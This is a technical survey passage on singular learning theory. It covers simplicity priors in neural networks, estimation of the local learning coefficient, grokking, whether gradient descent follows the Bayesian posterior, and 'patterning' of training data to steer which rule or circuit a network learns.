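Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this prior for functions that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1. Seven binary inputs can be set in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. They drew 100 million random weight settings for a ten-layer network and recorded which function each computed. They measured a function's complexity by how well its list of 128 outputs could be compressed.

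When the weights were drawn from a narrow distribution, a function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. The number of possible functions roughly doubles with each bit, so simple functions as a group were about as probable as complex ones, even though each simple function was far more probable than each complex one.

A distribution eight times as wide weakened this bias. The researchers estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but this did not offset the much larger number of complex ones. A small weakening of the bias can have a large effect. If a function's probability halved only with every two bits of complexity, 60-bit functions would together be about a million times more probable than 20-bit functions.

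Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, with 1,000 random starts for each target function, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the test half. Networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors on simple targets than those with the weaker bias, but both kinds did poorly on very complex ones. In networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution again led to more test errors.

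The width of the weight distribution also changes where training starts, so comparing test errors does not isolate the effect of the prior. But for the seven-input functions, Mingard and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to predict the complexity of the functions the trained networks would learn, and the predictions captured the main trends. The prior is therefore a convincing explanation for those functions, although how closely gradient descent follows the posterior in general remains an open question. The image data sets were too large for the same calculation. Mingard and colleagues present their result as explaining why large networks generalise at all, and do not address why one good network outperforms another.

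Some language models also favour simple functions when they infer a rule from examples in a prompt. Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples that fitted two rules, copying the first bit or taking the majority of three other bits, and it consistently copied the first bit. As with Mingard's networks, this shows which function the model favoured but not how the model computed it.

The penalty λ log n has no role in Mingard's calculation, which converts each output to a definite label. The likelihood is therefore 1 if a function gets every training label right and 0 otherwise. If two functions both fit the data, adding more examples that they both fit doesn't change their relative odds. The value of λ does matter with a graded loss, which also penalises outputs that are only slightly off.

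### Counting functions, mechanisms and regions

The function-level razor can disagree with a comparison of mechanisms. Suppose two functions, A and B, fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs. The parameter settings that compute A form a single region with a volume of 30 units, while those that compute B form 100 separate regions of one unit each. If the prior is flat, B has a posterior probability of 100/130, or 77%, and its answers get that much weight wherever the two functions disagree. But a comparison of mechanisms would favour A, because its region is 30 times as probable as any one of B's.

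Which mechanism is the most probable depends on how many of B's regions share one. Suppose that A's region contains one mechanism:

| Mechanisms that compute B | Volume of each | Most probable mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100, with one region each | 1 | A's (30 against 1) |
| 4, with 25 regions each | 25 | A's (30 against 25) |
| 2, with 50 regions each | 50 | B's two, tied (50 against 30) |
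| 1, with all 100 regions | 100 | B's (100 against 30) |

The probabilities of the functions are the same in every row, so we cannot use them to tell which mechanism is most probable. We cannot use the local learning coefficient of a single region either, because it does not depend on how many other regions contain the same mechanism. Duplication from reordering neurons mostly cancels when we compare solutions. Reordering five different neurons in a layer gives 120 copies of a solution, but most competing solutions have just as many. The effect does not cancel if one solution has several identical neurons, because swapping those does not produce a new copy.

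With a graded loss, the answer can also change as data accumulate. Suppose the volumes above are the posterior weights at 100 observations, and λ is lower by 1/2 for A's region than for each of B's. The odds of A against B then grow as the square root of n, so they rise from 30:100 to 300:100 by 10,000 observations. A's mechanism is the most probable in every row of the table, and now A is also the more probable function.

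### What follows for mechanisms

For a fixed model and prior, one can compare mechanisms by the probability that a network drawn from the posterior uses each one. This is the total posterior probability of the regions that implement the mechanism. Lotfi and colleagues accept the marginal likelihood as a test of fixed hypotheses, and "the network uses this mechanism" can be such a hypothesis, so their objections do not rule out this comparison.

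This probability depends on the prior much as the scores of whole models do. Suppose one mechanism needs precise values for ten weights and another for twelve, and both leave the remaining weights free. Doubling the prior's range for every weight halves the first mechanism's share of the prior ten times and the second's twelve times, so the odds in favour of the first rise by a factor of four. Neither mechanism predicts better than before, and neither λ has changed.

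A higher posterior probability is also not evidence that a mechanism will do better on unfamiliar inputs. If two mechanisms give different outputs only on inputs outside the training set, every factor in the marginal likelihood is a prediction for an input on which they agree, so the data never test them where they differ.

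## Do trained networks follow the posterior's preference?

The posterior's preferences apply to networks sampled from the exact posterior, but nobody trains a large network that way. Engineers start from random weights, reduce the loss by gradient descent on small batches of examples, and keep the single solution they reach. To find out whether such solutions tend to have a low λ, we first need a way to estimate λ in networks too large for an exact calculation.

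### How to estimate λ

The standard method, due to Lau and colleagues, starts from a trained solution w* and samples parameters near it with probability proportional to e^(−nβK(w)). Here K is again the excess loss, and β is the inverse temperature. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a smaller β lets the samples spread to higher losses. If the volume of parameters with excess loss below ε shrinks as ε^λ, the samples have an average excess loss of about λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ recovers the coefficient:

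estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

For the excess loss w², the samples follow a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) and the formula gives exactly 1/2. For w⁴, it gives 1/4. Levine's theoretical choice is β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million observations.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the parameters down the gradient of the loss on a small batch, as in ordinary training, but also pulls them slightly back towards w* and adds Gaussian noise. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that researchers have estimated λ this way in large networks and found that changes in the estimate during training go along with changes in behaviour.

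Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used a typical procedure in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They ran eight chains of 4,000 steps from each network, discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain, and averaged the loss over the rest.

### Where the estimate is fragile

The formula is exact only in the limit of large nβ, and experiments often use much smaller values. Carroll and colleagues set nβ to 30, and so does *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026). For the loss a²b² on the square from −1 to 1, where λ is 1/2, the formula gives about 0.42 at nβ = 72,000 and 0.31 at nβ = 30. The shortfall comes from the multiplicity m and shrinks only logarithmically as nβ grows.

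The strength of the pull towards w*, written γ, can matter much more. With nβ = 30, a sampler that has fully settled would give these results for two valleys that differ only in steepness:

| Excess loss | True λ | Estimate with γ = 0.01 | Estimate with γ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w² | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.01w² | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

Carroll and colleagues used γ = 0.01, and Cullen and colleagues used γ = 5. With the stronger pull of γ = 5, the estimate is roughly the number of directions steeper than some threshold, so it depends on steepness as well as degeneracy, even though steepness has no effect on λ. When Cullen and colleagues varied the sampler's settings on a single trained network, the estimates changed by orders of magnitude. They therefore kept the settings fixed across their experiments and interpreted only the differences between estimates.

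The chains may also stop too early. Carroll and colleagues applied a standard test that compares the start of each chain with its end, and most chains failed it badly. They disregarded the failures because the two parts differed by less than 2% at 22 of the 25 checkpoints they examined. The chains that visibly had not settled came from fully trained networks with few training tasks. These networks represent the memorising solution in their main comparison, so the λ for that solution is the least certain value in the comparison.

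Another problem arises in the middle of training, when the network is not yet at a minimum. The sampler can then move downhill and reach an average loss below the starting loss, which makes the estimate negative. Cai (2026) calculates this for a linear loss in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*. With nβ = 30, γ = 1 and a gradient of length 0.1, the standard formula gives −9.

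Cai prefers to measure how much the loss varies among the samples, which avoids needing a reference loss at w*. But evaluating the loss on small batches adds noise, which made up an estimated 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40 in five small networks trained on handwritten digits. The raw variance then fell until epoch 100 in every run, but once Cai subtracted the noise, the variance reached a low in mid-training and then rose. This noise mostly cancels in the standard formula, which averages losses. Still, the example is a reason not to read too much into the shape of a single curve.

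### Generalising first and memorising later

Carroll and colleagues used these estimates to test whether networks trade loss against λ as a posterior would. Their transformers had 2.65 million parameters and read sequences of 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight random numbers, and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The task is the set of eight weights in this sum. These weights stay the same within a sequence but vary between sequences, so the network has to infer them from earlier pairs. Each training sequence used one of M fixed tasks.

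There are two good ways to make the predictions. Ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear rule, estimates the eight weights from the pairs so far and works for any task. The memorising method compares the pairs with each of the M training tasks and averages those tasks, giving more weight to the ones that fit better. It has a lower loss than ridge regression on the training distribution but does worse on new tasks. The two methods differ most on the early pairs of a sequence, when there is little evidence about the task.

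Carroll and colleagues trained one network for each value of M, for 150,000 steps, and tracked its loss on new tasks:

| Training tasks (M) | Step with lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2,570 | memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 362 | 28,300 | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |

The networks ended up memorising when trained on 128 tasks or fewer, and close to ridge when trained on 362 or more. Between 16 and 128 tasks, they first approached ridge and then moved away from it, so their performance on new tasks improved and then got worse. Networks trained on only a few tasks memorised without first approaching ridge.

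Carroll and colleagues explain this with the posterior odds formula, in which the loss gap is multiplied by n and the λ gap only by log n. With very few tasks, memorising should have both the lower loss and the lower λ, so nothing favours ridge at any stage. With more tasks, memorising still has the lower loss but needs a higher λ, so ridge should win early and lose later. The estimates broadly agree with this explanation. The estimated λ of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks, and it overtook the estimate for ridge at around the point where networks began to pass through ridge before memorising. Above 32 tasks, however, it stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that the networks may have memorised the tasks only approximately.

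The behaviour above the threshold is harder to explain. If memorising has a lower loss, a posterior must eventually switch to it, even if the memorising solution's λ is very high. Yet networks trained on 362 or more tasks never left ridge. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations, including too little training, but reach no firm conclusion.

A rough calculation suggests that the exact posterior would not have needed more data. The λ of any solution is at most about half the number of parameters, or 1.3 million here. The networks had seen 153.6 million sequences by the end of training, when even a λ gap of 1.3 million offsets a loss gap of only 0.16. The loss gap between the two ideal methods is probably several times larger for 362 tasks, because three or four pairs are usually enough to tell which task is in use, whereas ridge needs about eight pairs to determine eight unknown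 weights. So if the network can represent the memorising method at all, a posterior should have switched to it well before the end of training.

That leaves two main possibilities. The network may be unable to represent a good enough memorising method for so many tasks. Smaller networks had only slightly lower thresholds, which suggests that capacity is at most part of the answer. Gradient descent may instead have got stuck where a posterior would not. Carroll and colleagues found some support for this in the estimates, which fell late in training for every M. In earlier work on a similar network, many internal weights collapsed to zero during such a fall, which could make it hard for the network to learn anything new afterwards.

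Estimates from the middle of training only partly fit the theory. For some of the smaller values of M, the estimated λ jumped at about the time the network switched from ridge to memorising, as the theory predicts. For larger values of M at which the network still memorised, the jump was weaker or absent.

The experiment makes it plausible that something like λ affects the course of training. But the two methods give different outputs on the training inputs, so the experiment tests a tradeoff between loss and λ and cannot show what training does when the losses are equal.

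### Grokking

Grokking comes closer to the equal-loss case. A network that groks fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. The early and late solutions both have almost no training error but behave differently on other inputs.

Cullen and colleagues studied it in networks that learn addition modulo a prime number p, with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. In the main experiment, p was 53, the hidden layer had 1,024 neurons, and the networks trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums. The researchers estimated λ from the training sums alone. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimate rose to a peak during the memorising phase and then fell as accuracy on the held-out sums increased. Larger learning rates went with a lower peak and a shorter delay.

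We would expect this if training drifts towards solutions with lower λ once the loss is nearly zero. However, the pull in these estimates was strong enough to make them sensitive to steepness. Cullen and colleagues also measured the total curvature of the loss, which rose and fell with the estimated λ until the end of the grokking phase. After accuracy had levelled off, curvature rose again while the estimate kept falling, so the estimate is not simply total curvature. But the change in the estimate that coincides with generalisation could still largely reflect a change in steepness.

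The networks also trained with weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, and other researchers have linked grokking to changes in weight size. A lower λ could accompany that process without causing it.

The exact formulas for λ that Cullen and colleagues use to support their interpretation give the memorising solution the lower coefficient, not the higher one as they claim. For a memorising solution with the hidden weights frozen at their random starting values, λ lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, where K is the number of hidden neurons. For a generic late solution, λ is ½K(3p − 1). With p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the late one.

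The main reason is that the two numbers refer to different parameter spaces. The first covers only the 54,272 output weights, because the hidden weights are fixed. The second covers all 162,816 weights, minus one rescaling for each neuron. Comparing posterior probabilities requires both coefficients to be in the same space, and a memorising solution would have a higher λ if its hidden weights could vary too.

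The second number also seems too high for this task. At an ordinary solution, λ is half the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the outputs. The 2,809 sums have 148,877 outputs in total, so λ should be at most about 74,400. The formula gives a higher value because it includes changes that would affect the outputs only if someone entered two different first numbers at once, which never happens. The estimates use only the training sums, about 1,124, which lowers the limit to about 29,800. A generic memorising solution in the full space would probably also have a λ close to this limit, so generic counting gives no reason to expect a difference between the two solutions.

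If the late solution does have a lower λ, some special structure must be the cause. Cullen and colleagues allow for this by replacing K in the formula with an effective number of neurons when fewer distinct neurons could compute the same function. Each effective neuron adds 79 to λ, so the late value drops below 27,136 only if there are at most 343 of them. This is possible, since networks that learn modular addition often use a few regular patterns, but Cullen and colleagues did not measure the effective number.

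They did find that the final estimate of λ grew in proportion to the width of the hidden layer, even though networks of every width learned to generalise. They conclude that a wide network is not just a narrow one with redundant neurons added. This doesn't quite follow, because redundant neurons could also make λ grow in proportion to width. A neuron whose 53 output weights are all zero can still add up to 26.5 to λ, since moving those weights away from zero changes the network's output. The slope would be smaller, but the estimates are not calibrated well enough to tell the two slopes apart.

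The theory does not explain the delay itself. For a fixed set of training examples, the posterior does not change over time, so it cannot favour the memorising solution at first and switch later. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this. They use λ only to determine which solution the posterior favours, and treat the timing of the network's move between solutions as a matter of training dynamics.

### A case where training ignores the amount of data

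The gate model, f = a(b·x₁ + c·x₂) where the true function is zero, is simple enough that training can be compared exactly with the posterior. The posterior odds of the shut gate (a = 0) over the zero weights (b = c = 0) grow as the square root of n.

If we train by gradient descent in very small steps on the average loss, a² and b² + c² shrink at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant and whichever starts smaller reaches zero. Training therefore shuts the gate if a² starts below b² + c² and sets the weights to zero if it starts above.

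With starting values drawn from a standard Gaussian, the first outcome has a probability of 1/√2, or about 71%. The odds in favour of the shut gate are therefore 2.4 to 1, however much data there is. Training and the posterior favour the same solution, but for different reasons. If the starting values of a have twice the standard deviation of the others, the probability falls to 45%, so training slightly favours the solution with the higher λ.

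With ten inputs instead of two, training from standard Gaussian starting values shuts the gate about 99% of the time. The solution with the lower λ leaves more parameters free, and a random start is more likely to lie where training leads to it. This may be a fairly general reason why gradient descent and the posterior often agree. The agreement would then depend on how much of the starting distribution leads to each solution, and λ would be only a rough guide to that.

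Real training also has noise, which can move a network from one solution to another. If each step added Gaussian noise of the right size, the network would eventually visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability, although this could take extremely long. The noise in ordinary training comes from using small batches. Unlike that Gaussian noise, it varies across parameter space and disappears wherever the network fits every example exactly, because every example's gradient is then zero. Cullen and colleagues cite work that treats small-batch training as approximate sampling from a posterior, but the argument assumes that the noise changes little between nearby parameters.

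*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes the problem similarly. Watanabe's results concern a growing sample, but training minimises the loss on one fixed sample. The paper considers it still an open question whether the singularities of that loss can explain how training moves among near-optimal solutions.

### Does gradient descent behave like a Bayesian sampler?

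Two earlier studies gave some reason to think that trained networks follow the posterior's preference. In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared how often training reached a given function with that function's posterior probability, approximated using Gaussian processes. The two were closely correlated across a range of architectures and data sets. They concluded that the posterior largely determines which functions a network learns, while details such as the batch size and the choice of optimiser matter less.

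That study supports the razor for functions. It counts networks that give the same labels to the test inputs as one function. Training could therefore match the posterior perfectly in this comparison and still favor a different mechanism than the posterior does within each function.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues studied individual solutions of a tiny autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. When the network has to store several features in two dimensions, it can arrange their directions like the corners of a regular polygon. With more data, the posterior moved from arrangements with high loss and low λ to ones with lower loss and higher λ. During training, gradient descent moved through the same kinds of arrangement in the same general direction.

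Ordinary training only loosely resembles Bayesian learning, because it progresses with the number of training steps rather than the number of observations. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) therefore treats the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but treats its link to stages in ordinary training as a conjecture.

A more recent paper, *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), found closer agreement. It develops a Bayesian theory of when a transformer acquires a copy head, a component that copies information from earlier in the input. Networks trained with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, matched the theory after the researchers filtered out runs that got stuck in poor minima. A posterior can't get stuck this way, because it gives some probability to every region and most of it to the best ones. The result suggests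 that a successful run may end up roughly where the theory predicts, but it is weaker evidence of how often unfiltered runs do.

The most direct test for mechanisms with the same outputs would be to build a task that one network can solve in two known ways, establish which solution has the lower λ, and count how often training finds each from many random starts. The gate model shows that the test should also vary the amount of data and the starting distribution. If training follows the posterior, the preference for the lower-λ solution should strengthen with more data and depend little on where training starts. None of the experiments above has this design, though *Patterning* (2026) bases its reweighting of training data on the posterior's preference among equal-loss solutions.

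### Opposing staircases

Levine proposes a more theoretical way to connect training with the posterior, as one of the open problems in the survey for mathematicians. It concerns deep linear networks, which are trained to make the product of their layers' matrices equal a target matrix.

From small and suitably aligned starting weights, gradient descent learns the components of the target one at a time, the strongest first. With two matrices, the learned strength a of a component with target strength s follows

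τ × da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. The strength stays close to zero for a long time, then climbs quickly to s and stops. The loss therefore falls like a staircase, with a long flat stretch before each component and a sharp drop when the network learns it. On each flat stretch the network is close to a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

The "Opposing staircases" problem is whether a measure of complexity rises in steps as the loss falls in steps. If it did, this would connect gradient descent to the theory in a case where both sides can be calculated. But λ is defined only at a minimum. At a saddle, some nearby parameters have a lower loss, so the volume of parameters that do at least nearly as well does not shrink to zero.

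Levine suggests one replacement, the exponent with which the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, shrinks as ε does. We can test this in the smallest two-layer network, which has one weight in each layer, a and b, and the loss ½(s − ab)². The saddle is at a = b = 0. Close to it, the loss differs from the saddle's by about s × ab, and the volume where this difference is below ε in size shrinks in proportion to ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the exponent is 1. At the learned solution, where ab = s, the exponent is 1/2. It therefore falls as the network learns, when it ought to rise.

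Even in larger networks, the exponent cannot keep rising as the network learns more components. Near a saddle, the loss takes values both above and below its value at the saddle, so a surface of parameters with exactly the saddle's loss passes through the neighbourhood. The volume of a thin layer around that surface shrinks no faster than ε, which limits the exponent to at most 1 at every saddle. Any second staircase would therefore need a different measure.

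As a first check, Levine suggests running the standard estimator along a simulated staircase, which is possible because the formula gives a number at any parameters. Cai's calculation shows that on a slope or near a saddle, the sampler can slide towards lower losses, by an amount that depends on the strength of the pull towards the starting point. A rising curve of estimates would therefore mean little unless it kept its shape when that strength changed.

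## Can training data be chosen to favour a wanted mechanism?

The posterior's preference between solutions depends on the training data as well as the network, so a designer could try to change it by changing the data. George Wang and Daniel Murfet described a method for this in *Patterning* in January 2026. Their main test used a task in which two rules give the same answer on every training input. The datasets they built changed which rule networks learned, but λ may not be the reason.

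### Two rules for parentheses

Li and colleagues designed the task, in which a network accepts or rejects a string of up to 40 parentheses. One possible rule, "equal counts", accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses. The other, "properly nested", also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. Both rules accept "(())", but only equal counts accepts "))((".

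A string's height at any point is the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. The string has equal counts if its height ends at zero, and it is properly nested if the height also never drops below zero.

Li and colleagues excluded every string on which the rules disagree from the training data, so a network following either rule gets perfect training accuracy. They then tested the networks on 1,000 of the excluded strings. Their out-of-distribution accuracy is the share of these strings that a network rejects, so a network that checks for proper nesting scores 100% and one that checks for equal counts scores 0%.

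They trained 270 transformers with different depths, numbers of attention heads, amounts of weight decay and random seeds. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the training kind, but they behaved very differently on the excluded ones:

| Layers | Networks | Accepted every excluded string | Rejected at least 90% of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
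| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Many networks fell in between, and only three rejected every excluded string. Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed a cruder rule on these strings, accepting those that began with "(" and rejecting the rest. They can't have relied on this rule in training, because it gets half of the unacceptable training strings wrong.

Weight decay made equal counts more common in networks with one or three layers, but proper nesting more common in those with two. LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, all rejected more than 60% of the excluded strings. Neither rule seems to be simpler for every architecture. We would expect this if the preference depends on λ, though other explanations would fit too. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the data moved out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

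### Predicting the rule from inside the network

Li and colleagues based their predictions on attention heads, the units that determine which earlier symbols a network draws on. On training inputs, some heads consistently separated the positions where the height was below zero from the others. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the excluded strings. But about a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

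A predictor's score here is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5. On networks held out at random, a predictor using the heads scored 0.85 and one using only depth, width and weight decay scored 0.95, so examining the heads was unnecessary for familiar settings. On combinations of depth and weight decay absent from the training data, the predictor using the heads scored 0.73 and the one using the settings scored 0.54.

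The attention heads that predict whether a network follows the nesting rule do not always help it do so. When Li and colleagues forced all attention to be uniform, which removes the heads' patterns, networks whose heads had picked out the positions below zero rejected fewer of the excluded strings. Networks with another common type of head, which switches its focus depending on whether the string ends below zero, rejected more. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. Networks that follow the nesting rule can therefore differ internally, so selecting for this rule selects a way of generalising without fixing the mechanism in detail.

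### How patterning chooses the data

Patterning starts from a susceptibility, which measures how a posterior average responds to a small shift in the training data. Suppose a fraction h of the data comes from a new source. The loss at parameters w changes from L(w) to L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. Before normalisation, this multiplies the posterior density at w by e^(−nβhΔL(w)), where β is again the inverse temperature. This shifts probability from parameters that do badly on the new source to those that do well.

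Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the parameters, and ⟨φ⟩ its posterior average. Differentiating the average gives

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0 = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where χ is the susceptibility and Cov is the covariance under the original posterior. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, trace this identity to statistical physics, where it relates a magnet's response to an outside field to its natural fluctuations. Its practical advantage is that one can estimate the response to many different changes in the data from a single set of samples, without retraining. As in the estimation of λ, the samples come from the neighbourhood of one trained network, which *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats as a local Bayesian model.

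To choose between the two rules, Wang and Murfet took φ to be the excess loss near a network that follows one of them, because nβ times its average is the standard estimate of λ. Each training string k then has two susceptibilities, Nₖ for the nesting solution and Eₖ for the equal-counts solution. To favour nesting, we want small changes sₖ in the weights of the strings that lower the first estimate and raise the second by the same amount:

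Σ Nₖsₖ = −ε and Σ Eₖsₖ = ε

Many sets of changes satisfy both equations. The smallest one, measured by its sum of squares, has the form sₖ = uEₖ + vNₖ. If the two lists are uncorrelated and each has sum of squares a, substituting this form gives ua = ε and va = −ε, so

sₖ = (ε/a) × (Eₖ − Nₖ)

Here is an example with four strings, for which a = 4:

| String | N | E | Change in weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
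| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −ε/2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | +ε/2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Strings 1 and 4 affect both solutions equally, so their weights stay the same. If the lists are correlated or differ in size, the formula needs correction terms, but Wang and Murfet used the gap Eₖ − Nₖ as a guide.

### One hundred networks on each dataset

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training strings for 30 of Li's networks. They compared the three networks with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy (about 0.91) to the three with the lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0). Two kinds of string stood out, and both rules reject them.

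An "almost nested" string is a properly nested one followed by two extra closing parentheses, such as "(()())))". An "almost equal" string has two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and its running count of opening minus closing parentheses is below zero for most of its length, as in "))(())". Based on the susceptibilities, more almost nested strings in the training data should have raised λ for nesting, and more almost equal strings should have raised λ for equal counts.

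Instead of applying the formula's weights, Wang and Murfet generated thousands of new strings of each kind and swapped them in for randomly chosen rejected strings. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset and re-estimated λ for 15 of the original networks:

| Training data | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy | Estimated λ compared with the original data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.310 | |
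| Extra almost-nested strings | 0.004 | Higher for nesting, hardly changed for equal counts |
| Extra almost-equal strings | 0.497 | Lower for both, much more so for nesting |

With the extra almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned equal counts. This is a large effect, given that the training data contained no string on which the two rules give different answers. The other dataset was meant to favour nesting by making equal counts more complex. It did move the average towards nesting, but it lowered the complexity estimate for nesting instead.

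Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes may have been too large for a theory of infinitesimal shifts. Going by the frequencies they report for random strings, almost-nested strings rose from about 0.5% of the rejected strings to about 37%, and almost-equal strings rose from about 4% to about 70%.

On the original data, most networks learned equal counts. If training followed the posterior, we would expect that rule to have the lower λ there. Wang and Murfet plot the estimates but discuss only how they changed between datasets, not which rule had the lower λ on the original data. Li and colleagues found that networks usually take longer to settle on nesting, which could also explain why equal counts was more common.

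### Can reweighting change λ?

For solutions that fit the training data perfectly, changing the weights of the examples should not change the exact λ. The excess loss for these solutions is a weighted sum of non-negative losses on individual examples, so if no weight changes by more than a factor of 100, neither does the excess loss at any setting of the parameters. Excess losses that stay within constant factors of each other have the same λ. Wang and Murfet reweighted examples in this way, since both kinds of string they added already occurred in the original distribution.

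The estimates can change because they depend on the steepness of the loss as well as on λ. Wang and Murfet set nβ to 100 and γ, the pull towards the trained network, to 500. With those settings, a sampler that had fully converged would give about 0.14 for an excess loss of w² and 0.22 for 2w², although λ is 1/2 for both. Trained networks fit the data only approximately, so the exact argument doesn't strictly apply to them, but steepness probably explains at least part of the measured change.

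A change in steepness can still shift the posterior by changing the constant terms of the free energy. If a solution's loss becomes twice as steep in 100 independent directions, the posterior probability of its region falls by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Patterning could therefore work through an Occam factor, as Wang and Murfet believe, but the effect would not grow with more data.

A susceptibility is also not quite the derivative of λ, although *Structural Inference* (2025) describes one version of it as a kind of "rate of change" of the local learning coefficient. The formula holds φ fixed at the old excess loss while the posterior shifts, whereas λ on the new data depends on the new excess loss. Suppose new data make an excess loss of w² 10% steeper. Without a pull, nβ times the average of the old excess loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45, while λ stays at 1/2. With Wang and Murfet's pull,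 the old quantity falls from 0.143 to 0.139, but the estimate on the new data rises to 0.153, so the susceptibility has the wrong sign. This might help explain why the second dataset did not behave as planned, but it does not explain why the first one did.

Elliott and Murfet acknowledge a related limit. When the loss is exactly quadratic, λ does not respond at leading order to shifts in the data. They argue that susceptibilities are informative for neural networks because a network's loss has higher-order structure.

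### A simpler explanation of the result

One might have predicted both results from the strings themselves, without knowing about λ. In the original data, a drop below zero is a useful sign that a string should be rejected. About 81% of random strings of length 20 with unequal counts have such a drop. In an almost-nested string, the height stays at or above zero until the last two symbols, so a network can't reject the string by detecting an earlier drop but can always reject it by checking the final count. Training on these strings should therefore favour counting more than training on the original data does.

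Almost-equal strings have the opposite effect. Their counts are nearly right, which makes them harder to reject by counting. But Wang and Murfet's recipe requires the running count to have spent at least as much time below zero as above it at every point in the string, so every almost-equal string begins with ")", and a network can reject them all by looking at the first symbol. This explanation also fits the unplanned change in λ, since strings that are easy to reject by nesting could well lower the estimate for the nesting rule.

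It also makes the rise to 0.497 harder to interpret. A network can reject about 55% of the excluded strings just by rejecting every string that begins with ")". Wang and Murfet report that more networks learned nesting, but some of the rise could come from partial use of this shortcut. Li and colleagues saw only one-layer networks adopt the shortcut outright, so it is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

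The susceptibilities helped find the strings, but Wang and Murfet picked out the patterns by eye. For the almost-equal set, they passed over slightly more extreme strings because those were harder to interpret. A better test would use strings for which the susceptibilities and an ordinary reading of the task predict opposite results.

The method also needed a lot of prior knowledge. Wang and Murfet had already trained networks of both kinds and used the excluded strings to tell them apart. Anyone with such a test could train many networks and keep one that passes, or add some of the excluded strings to the training data with the right labels. Patterning would be most useful when neither option is possible, but it is then less clear how to get examples of both solutions.

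### Strengthening or suppressing a circuit

Patterning also worked on a language model with 3 million parameters, where the target was an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continue a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then multiplied their weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four networks at each level. Multiplying by 0 almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Multiplying by 4 made it form sooner, often with three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The direction of the effect is again unsurprising, because the tokens were mostly parts of repeated phrases. Computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once.

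### A larger test on a reward model

The first practical application was *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026), which used the method on a reward model, a network that scores answers so that a language model can learn to give better ones. Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers. This one was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, trained on 74,508 pairs of answers in which one was marked as better.

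They did not target λ. They used the model's loss on three parts of a benchmark called RM-Bench. The better answer has the showier style in the Easy part and the plainer style in the Hard part, and in the Normal part both answers have the same style. The researchers asked for a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard, then retrained the model on the reweighted pairs. Average accuracy over five runs changed as follows:

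| Part | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The model became much less biased towards style but no better at judging content, since accuracy fell slightly when the styles matched. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy nearly closed for chat questions, with both at about 66%, but barely changed for computer code.

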